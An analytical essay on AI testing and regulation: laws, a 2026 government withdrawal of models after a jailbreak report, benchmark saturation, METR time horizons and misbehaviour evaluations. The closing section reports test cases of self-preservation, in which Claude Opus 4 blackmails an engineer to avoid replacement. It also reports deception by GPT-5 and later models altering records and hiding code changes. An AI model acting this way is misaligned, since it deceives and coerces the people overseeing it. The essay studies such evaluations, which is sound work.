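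Tests can be useful even without mandatory restrictions. A developer can act on a result voluntarily, and most of the benefits to alignment research don't depend on any law. Test results also help experts decide what to work on and how urgent it is. But developers are least likely to act voluntarily when they would lose the most by it. Apollo itself predicted growing friction, since a more capable model is both riskier and more profitable to release. Testing without regulation may therefore become less valuable as models become more dangerous.

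### Whether testing takes effort away from rules

The adviser gave no figures for how much effort testing diverts. Money is most likely to move between the two fields, since they share some funders. People move less easily, because an engineer who left METR might well go to an AI company, and few would become lobbyists.

Evaluators also do some governance work. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a team that turns technical findings into policy proposals. Apollo's *Our Current Policy Positions* reports meetings with officials from the European AI Office, Britain, Singapore and a United Nations advisory body. METR has a contract to help the AI Office work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

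The adviser also alleged that evaluators sometimes have reason to side with companies against regulation. This is plausible because evaluators need access to the companies' models. But they also have a reason to want more regulation, since mandatory audits would bring them work. Apollo Research had warned in 2023 that an auditing organisation might lobby for more regulation "rather than good regulation".

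Several readers of *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* replied that lawmakers need a working method before they can require anyone to use it. If competent testers already exist, a law can require companies to work with them. Otherwise, a legislature has to create an agency with broad powers and let it invent the tests later, which one reader thought would need more political will and might produce a bureaucracy that achieves little. This is a good argument for having built the field but a weaker one for enlarging it, because the methods only have to be good enough for a law to refer to them.

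*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* makes a milder proposal than the adviser's. Using METR as its example, it questions whether measuring general capabilities is still a good strategy and suggests that organisations shift some of their effort to other work. An evaluator's staff could do that without a funder having to close the organisation.

### Who has to prove what

One reader pointed out that a new product in a common-law country is generally legal until lawmakers restrict it. The burden of proof therefore falls on members of the public who want restrictions, but evaluators did not put it there. The same reader compared AI with medicines. In 1962, after a public disaster and decades of weaker rules, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration much stronger powers, and drug makers have since had to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The comparison supports the evaluators'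 view of how regulation tends to develop and the adviser's view of who should eventually bear the burden of proof.

A law could also use tests and still put the burden on companies. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose requiring developers to publish and defend every assumption behind a claim that tests show a model is safe. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the testers have thought of every serious threat, that a model which fails the proxy tasks would also be unable to cause the real harm, and that the testers have brought out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the defence. If it was inadequate for a high-risk system, development would have to stop.

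That rule would be very strict. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions when the worry is misuse by people, but currently see no way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might cause harm by methods no human would think of. A regulator who agreed would halt much of the work on frontier models. The adviser's objection therefore applies to testing under permissive rules, since the same tests would serve the adviser's aim if the rules were strict enough.

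Reassuring results remain a problem in the meantime. One reader argued that telling a busy official that a model cannot yet cause some catastrophe may make the official more complacent. Apollo Research acknowledged that audits could do net harm by creating false confidence, and hoped that careful wording and better methods would prevent this.

### What the law requires

The adviser wrote of Apollo's assumptions about regulation, "There is no such regulation." Readers replied by citing laws including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws disprove the adviser's claim only if they require outside tests or action on the results.

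The EU AI Act comes closest. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that by default covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave badly. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Developers may do this testing themselves, but the European Commission can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can tell the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. This is almost exactly the link between evaluation results and action that Apollo had assumed. It is also very new, since the Act let the Commission enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026.

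The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Meta refused to sign it. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to independent external evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable under criteria they write themselves.

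California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must state how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation such as ignoring its own framework, but it cannot block a model because of a bad evaluation result.

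New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, now follows SB 53 closely. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), an order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on testing sets no consequence for a bad result, and it rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

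The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that this could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition covers too few models, or the review is too short. The order also focuses on cybersecurity, so it does little to measure whether a model could help make a bioweapon or escape human control. Congress had not filled the gap by July, when bills to require testing before release were still proposals.

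| Rule | Must the developer test? | Must an outsider test? | Can a bad result stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No, but the Commission can | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, under its own framework | No | Only if the developer's framework provides for it |
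| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, under its own framework | No | Only if the developer's framework provides for it |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No, but the government may with the developer's consent | Not under the order |

The adviser was therefore wrong about Europe and mostly right about the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

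Ten days after the order, the US government took two of the world's most capable models off the market without any law on AI testing.

Anthropic had been cautious with its Mythos models. CyberScoop reports that the company had declined to release Mythos publicly and supplied it to organisations for cyber defence. In June it launched a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards that passed sensitive questions to older, weaker models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break those safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

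Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and another cybersecurity researcher reported getting past the safeguards. Amazon flagged the problem to the government, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with the administration, a person close to the White House told Semafor. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too.

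On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day.

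People disagree about whether the finding justified this. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which rival models could find without a jailbreak. By that standard, it argued, the government would have to stop almost every new frontier model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, also thought the response was "way out of line" with the research, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first and refused. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

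The legal basis was improvised. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the letter was most probably based on a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used that power for shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to.

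OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that this should not become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the two cases as proof that the voluntary order had created an involuntary licensing system. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for covered models but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the scheme "'voluntary' in name only".

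Under a system like this, the government can act on a test result, but nobody outside it can tell which result will trigger action. Just Security contributors also expected courts to strike down any permit scheme without a basis in statute. A developer that wants the government's goodwill may comply anyway, but the restriction then depends on what one administration happens to want.

In its statement on the withdrawal, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set by statute and based on technical facts. Apollo had assumed in 2023 that worrying results would lead to action, and such a law would provide that action. The statement did not specify who would do the testing or how bad a result would have to be to justify a block.

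### Whether a test result has ever stopped a model

The adviser believed that no model had ever been "blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment" because of an outside evaluation. The known cases suggest that governments have almost never done this, but that companies have sometimes held back their own models.

| Model | What the testing showed | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
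| Early version of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo found frequent deception and advised against deploying it | Anthropic | Anthropic released a later version after further training |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI wanted more safety tests first | OpenAI | The release slipped by some weeks |
| Mythos, 2026 | Strong hacking abilities | Anthropic | No public release; access for cyber defenders |
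| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Amazon and another researcher reported a way past Fable's safeguards | US Commerce Department | Both models offline until 1 July |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | The government published no result | OpenAI, under government pressure | Release at first only to vetted organisations |

Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers routinely replace early versions and Anthropic might never have released the one Apollo tested. Mythos is a better example of a developer giving up sales because of what a model could do, though the decision was Anthropic's own. Fable 5 is the only clear case in which a government forced a company to withdraw a model after an outside test, and the model was already on sale. The testers who prompted the withdrawal worked for a large investor with access to the White House, while the organisations that had tested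 the model before launch had no power to hold it back.

The strength of the finding doesn't explain the response either. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that simple prompts immediately broke the safeguards of the language models it studied, and that more sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours. No government withdrew those models. By 2026 the models were far more capable and officials were more alarmed, so a narrower finding had a much larger effect. Better tests in 2024 would not have made up for the lack of political will.

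### Complements

Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one makes the other worth more. Let E be the amount of evaluation, G the amount of governance and R the resulting reduction in risk. A simple formula for complements is

R = E^0.5 × G^0.5

which is the square root of E times G. Suppose E is 100 and G is 25, in invented units that cost the same in both fields. Then R is 10 × 5 = 50. The marginal values are again slopes:

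- extra unit of governance: 0.5 × (E/G)^0.5 = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- extra unit of evaluation: 0.5 × (G/E)^0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

An extra unit of governance adds four times as much as an extra unit of evaluation because there is a quarter as much governance. Splitting the same 125 units equally would raise R from 50 to 62.5, and an extra unit of either would then add 0.5.

If the effects of the two fields simply add, so that R = 0.5E + 0.5G, every unit adds 0.5 and any split of the 125 units gives 62.5. A donor would then only need to know which field was more productive per dollar. Logarithmic returns lie between these cases, because the size of each field affects its own marginal value but not the other's. Under the formula for complements, doubling evaluation from 100 to 200 raises the value of an extra unit of governance from 1 to about 1.4. A donor who thinks others will keep spending heavily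 on evaluation therefore has more reason to fund governance.

The adviser's position is more extreme than either formula. If tests are worthless without matching rules, R is the smaller of E and G, and extra evaluation adds nothing until G exceeds E.

| Formula | Extra unit of evaluation adds | Extra unit of governance adds |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of E and G | 0 | 1 |
| E^0.5 × G^0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
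| 0.2E + E^0.5 × G^0.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.5E + 0.5G | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The record fits the third row best, though the 0.2 is only an illustration. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos shows that evaluation has some value without binding rules, and the added 0.2E represents that value. But the thousands of hours of testing before Fable's launch came with no power to stop the launch, and when the government used its power, it had no public standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. More governance would have made the testing more useful, and an agreed test would have made the government's decision easier to defend.

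Someone who prefers evaluation could believe that testing is valuable even without rules. For evaluation to match governance with these budgets, that value would have to be 0.75 per unit, three times what a unit of testing adds by working through rules. They could also believe that R depends more heavily on evaluation, since nobody has measured the exponents in the formula. If the exponents were 0.8 for evaluation and 0.2 for governance, an extra unit of either would add about 0.61, despite the fourfold difference in resources.

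The same arithmetic can be used to assess the claim that testing takes effort away from rules. Under the formula for complements, an extra unit of evaluation adds 0.25 directly, and each unit of governance it displaces subtracts 1. Evaluation does net harm if each extra unit displaces more than a quarter of a unit of governance. If each extra unit instead adds a tenth of a unit of governance, as METR's help for the European AI Office might, the total gain is 0.35.

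## Whether capability tests are running out

The calculations above treat every unit of evaluation as equally useful. Many people doubt this about capability tests, because frontier models now pass most of the older ones. They call the tests "saturated", a word that covers three separate claims.

People who call a test saturated may mean that the best models all get similar scores, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Or they may mean that testers can no longer use it to rule out a capability, which requires adequate evidence that a model falls below a stated level of danger. People who call the whole field saturated usually mean that more money or work on tests would achieve little.

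A test's ability to distinguish between models is separate from its ability to rule out a dangerous skill. If every model fails a very hard test, the scores don't show which model is best, but they are good evidence that none has the skill. Scores of 85% and 95% on a basic virology test distinguish between two models but can't show that either knows too little to be dangerous.

When an old test fails in either of these ways, a new one can become more valuable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability (all figures here are invented). Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would do $500 million of harm, and the safeguards cost $20 million. Without a test, the expected harm from releasing the model unprotected is $50 million, so the developer should buy the safeguards. With a perfect test, it would buy them only if the model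 were dangerous, at an expected cost of $2 million. The test is therefore worth $18 million.

A second test adds very little if the developer already has a good one, but once every model passes that test, a replacement is worth $18 million again. Returns diminish as useful tests accumulate, and saturation reduces the number that are still useful. Extra work on tests would still be a poor investment if a replacement cost more than $18 million or went out of date before anyone could use it.

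### The study of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined whether benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, still separate the best models. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They dropped those with unclear scoring, little use or poor data and added some to fill gaps, leaving 60. Most of these test general knowledge, language, mathematics or coding.

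They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems reachable. If the scores are indistinguishable but could still rise, they call it stagnated, though they admit that the two cases are often hard to tell apart.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. It divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce:

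R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ m]

index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the square root of the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use it instead of the full number so that a benchmark's size doesn't dominate the result. The index runs from 0 to 1, and they count 0.7 or more as high saturation. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, m is 20, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84.

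By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. The count depends heavily on the choice of m. Using all 400 questions in the formula instead of 20 lowers the example's index from 0.84 to 0.03, which would put that benchmark in the "low" group.

The index can also be high when models do badly. If the top five models all score between 2% and 3% on 400 questions, the index is about 0.96. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading such a cluster as mastery, but the count of 29 uses the index alone, so it may include benchmarks where the top models are stuck at low scores. "Nearly half" therefore estimates the share of benchmarks on which the top models score too closely to rank with confidence, and the share they have mastered could be lower.

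Akhtar and colleagues studied why benchmarks saturate. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, covering task design, data construction and evaluation format, and then tested five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference, though only 8 of the 60 were private |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | Their rate was higher, but they were also 16 months older on average |
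| Human-written benchmarks last longer than synthetic or mixed ones | Unclear, since the synthetic ones are recent; expert-written ones did better than crowdsourced ones of similar age |
| Closed formats such as multiple choice saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Some support for age, none for use after allowing for age |

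Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the factors together. But the rise with age was not statistically significant when age was considered alone, and the effect of the number of questions comes partly from how the index is calculated. In the example above, the same scores on 10,000 questions would give an index of 0.41 instead of 0.84.

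They also found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old had already saturated, which should probably matter more to a funder of new benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but hiring experts to write them may have.

### How METR computes a time horizon

General benchmarks rarely have a score that marks the start of danger. METR's time horizons come closer, because they express a model's ability as the length of human work it can replace. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR measures a horizon in four steps:

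1. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate.
2. It gives the model tools and runs it several times on each task. Software scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and staff check suspicious passes for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
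4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Suppose that h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, an invented value. The model would succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Since the success rate falls so slowly, a few results on long tasks can move the 50% point by many hours.

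In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The extra tasks made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's best estimate stayed near five hours, while the top of the confidence interval fell from about 21 hours to 12.

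### What happened with Claude Opus 4.6

Three weeks later METR published its result for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which passed over 80% of the tasks. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

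Suppose a regulator had set a danger level of 40 hours, about a working week. Testers could have ruled out that level for Opus 4.5, whose interval ended at 12 hours, but not for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. The set of tasks no longer provided a useful upper limit, though it still provided good evidence that Opus 4.6 could do at least five hours of such work.

The choice of statistical method now mattered more too. In March, METR (2026) found that excluding its public tasks cut the estimate from 12 hours to about seven. Almost all of the difference came from a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores were genuine.

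In a second check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. It had failed a few of these, but counting them as passes lowered the estimate to nine hours. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length. By May, METR had added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

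METR then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Testers had replaced a nearly exhausted test within nine months, which is strong evidence that capability tests can be renewed.

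METR also tried tasks without a checkable answer, where models had much more room to improve. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score work, so these tasks may not stay difficult for long.

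Outside researchers trust METR's trend more than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Forecasters can work with the trend, but testers need the horizon itself to show that a model is below a danger level.

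Equal percentage increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

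The results also don't carry over to other kinds of work. METR (2026) noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Nobody can use a software horizon to estimate how much a model would help someone grow a virus.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's safety policy at the time set extra requirements for the company once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher there. Anthropic had used automated tests of AI research skills to rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they no longer helped. The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said that the model could not do the job.

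These researchers used the model at work every day, which gave them evidence that no benchmark provides. The question was also about the exact job in the policy, so nobody had to guess how well a proxy task matched it.

But they also worked for a company that wanted to sell the model. Because they shared a financial interest and much of the same information, their 16 answers are much weaker evidence than 16 independent judgements. Even if they had been a random sample, a unanimous "no" from 16 people would be compatible with up to 17% of Anthropic's researchers disagreeing. A larger survey would fix the sampling problem but not the conflict of interest. An outsider without access to the company could not repeat the survey.

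A developer that can't rule out a capability may also act as though the model has it. Anthropic partly did this when it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Its policy required such a report only for models past the threshold. A precaution like this reduces the need for an exact test, provided it is easy enough for developers to adopt when in doubt.

Outside testers could do better than a survey by giving models real assignments and comparing the results with an employee's. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index of general ability. This shows that in November 2026, nine months after the survey, testers could still find job-like tasks on which the best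 models fell short. It doesn't prove that the 16 researchers were right, because Epoch's work differs from Anthropic's.

### Elicitation and ARC-AGI-3

Testers can also underestimate a model by testing it badly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark with the paper *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%.

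Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to an ARC Prize account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

A tester with only the standard score would have concluded that nearly a third of the test was too hard for the model. The choice of setup also affects which model looks best. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on that setup but well below Astra's score on the adapted one.

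Someone comparing products might prefer the standard setup because it treats every model alike. The adapted setup should get more weight when the aim is to rule out a danger, because a criminal or a hostile government would adapt its tools to the job and have more time than a tester to do it.

Even a software change that testers consider routine can alter a score. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o did significantly worse when METR moved to a new system for running its tests. On the same tasks, o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes with the old system and 78 with the new. METR thought the old system had probably helped the models perform slightly better. The effect was small compared with METR's other sources of error, and far smaller than the 30-point effect on ARC-AGI-3.

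Money spent on better elicitation can improve evaluation without any new tasks. Models that appear to fail a test by a wide margin may pass nearly all of it once a skilled team has spent a few weeks improving the setup. Any remaining failures would then be much stronger evidence that the models lack the capability.

### What replacements cost

Longer tasks are the obvious replacement for tests that models pass, but if testers want a measured human time for each task, people have to do it first. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and cost about $1 million at $300 an hour, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

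If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270. The same set of 50 tasks at that length would take 27,000 hours and cost about $8 million, which a funder as large as Coefficient Giving could still afford.

Extra money can't as easily shorten the time that testing takes. A person would need almost seven working weeks for one attempt at a 270-hour task, and on the same trend, models' time horizons would grow by about a third in that time. Once the tasks exist, METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure each new model.

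But testers may not need tasks that long. Cotra pointed out that people usually split a project of several months into shorter pieces and share them out. If models could do the same, any model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, and a year-long test would add little. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting up a large project well is difficult and someone usually needs to keep all of it in mind.

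Expert graders are another expense. METR's standard tasks have clear goals that software can check, which makes them cheap to score but unlike most jobs. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole than when it scored them automatically. Human grading therefore makes a test both harder and more realistic. It also requires people who know the field well enough to recognise poor work, so it depends on finding those people as much as on paying them.

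For some dangers, only a trial with people can show how much a model helps. A model may pass every written test in biology and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (a different Hong) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They brought 153 novices into a real laboratory and randomly assigned half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

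AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. About 5% of those with AI (roughly four people) completed them, against 7% of those without (roughly five). The results on individual tasks were less reassuring. A combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it couldn't rule out that the models more than doubled the chance of success on a typical step. Halving the range of uncertainty would take about four times as many participants, or roughly 600.

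The delay was as serious a problem as the size. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, the month in which Anthropic released Opus 4.6. For a developer deciding whether to release that model, the trial provided careful evidence only about its predecessors. A standing programme, with a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready for each new generation of models, would shorten the delay but cost far more than a single trial.

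### Epoch AI's case for optimism

Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks for Epoch AI, were more hopeful in a podcast on whether benchmarks are doomed. Adamczewski agreed that benchmarks cost more as models improve but suspected that their value would rise too, because knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is powerful. He said that if every other benchmark had saturated, the one team with a working test would have something extremely valuable. The replacement test in the example above was worth $18 million for the same reason.

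Burnham argued that even a benchmark that models do very well on the day it is released is useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a measurement. He was also less worried about how quickly benchmarks saturate. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and checked, appeared in late 2023, and he thought it saturated only in the winter of 2025, although much stronger reasoning models had come out in between.

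Adamczewski's answer to saturation is to find tasks that testers can make harder without inventing a new kind of test. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program using its documentation and a working copy it can run, but not the source code. The programs range from tiny utilities to ones with about 100,000 lines of code, and testers could in principle go up to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions.

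Models had made more progress than he expected before the benchmark was released. They could already rebuild a 16,000-line program that he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. Testers could respond by choosing larger programs, which supports his claim that the design leaves room for growth. But the design works only because the goal is completely precise, and the goals of research or management jobs rarely are. A model that fails to rebuild Linux might also still be able to do great harm.

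Burnham and Adamczewski also suggested ways to save time. Testers can try a few sample tasks on current models before committing months to a full benchmark. Much of the work can also be done in parallel, and Adamczewski thought three engineers would have finished MirrorCode much faster than he did largely on his own. When pressed for a number, he guessed that AI tools had doubled his speed.

AI seems to help least with deciding what to test. Burnham said the main difficulty in building Epoch's benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems was thinking of suitable problems, which models were not very good at. METR's staff came to a similar conclusion about the evaluations that models designed for them. A larger budget would not easily fix a shortage of good ideas for tests, unless it attracted more people who have them.

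Burnham's rule is that if someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still can't, a benchmark can be made from that task. This is a good reply to the claim that tests can no longer separate models. But failing a task rules out a danger only if any model that posed the danger could do the task. A model's failure to plan a good conference, for example, isn't evidence that it can't help someone make a bioweapon.

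### When the answer is no longer in doubt

A test can lose its value even if testers could build it cheaply and quickly. In the opening example, let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous. Without a test, the developer pays $20 million for safeguards or accepts an expected harm of $500 million × p, whichever is less. With a perfect test it pays an average of $20 million × p. In millions of dollars, the test is therefore worth

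min(20, 500p) − 20p

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|
| 1% | $4.8 million |
| 10% | $18 million |
| 50% | $10 million |
| 90% | $2 million |

A test is most valuable when the developer is unsure whether to buy the safeguards, and its value is small once the model is almost certainly dangerous. If the probability of danger is 90%, the developer should buy them anyway, and the test offers only a small chance of saving the money. This is a better argument for diminishing returns than the number of saturated benchmarks, but it has to be made separately for each capability. By late 2026 hardly anyone needed another test to learn that frontier models could write software at a professional level. It was much less certain whether they could guide a novice through laboratory work, and the best trial had used models more than a year old.

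Real tests are also imperfect, so their value is below the figures in the table. A funder choosing between proposals can ask what the tester expects to find and which decision a different result would change. When a model almost certainly has a capability, it is more useful to ask whether the model's safeguards hold and how it behaves when it has a chance to cause harm.

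## What misbehaviour evaluations can and cannot yet show

Testers use misbehaviour evaluations to estimate how often a model acts badly when it has the chance.

### How testers build one

One well-known example is a blackmail test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2025), the model worked for a fictional company and had access to its email. It learned from the emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions and left it two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. In most cases, it threatened to reveal the affair.

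Most tests of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Testers write a scenario in which the model has an opportunity, and often a motive, to do something its developer would not want.
2. They run the scenario many times, usually with small changes, because a model can respond differently each time.
3. A judge, often another AI model with written instructions, reads the transcript of each run and marks any bad behaviour.
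4. The testers report the bad runs as a share of the total.

Testers can automate most of this work. For its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic used an automated auditor, which worked from short seed instructions, and an automated judge, which summarised what happened.

The measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the scenario as well as the model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5's deception rate ranged from 3.4% to 21%, depending on how the instructions worded its goal. Testers can use such figures to compare models on the same scenarios, but not to estimate how often GPT-5 deceives ordinary users, who rarely give it instructions like these.

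### Why a perfect score is not a ceiling

A model can do no better on a capability test than solve every task. But a perfect score on a misbehaviour test means only that the model did nothing bad in the scenarios the testers tried, and it may still misbehave in others.

This has already happened with blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Opus 4 misbehaved in up to 96% of cases, while the later Claude Haiku 4.5 scored perfectly. On its alignment blog, Anthropic then published new scenarios that exposed other failures, including altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript.

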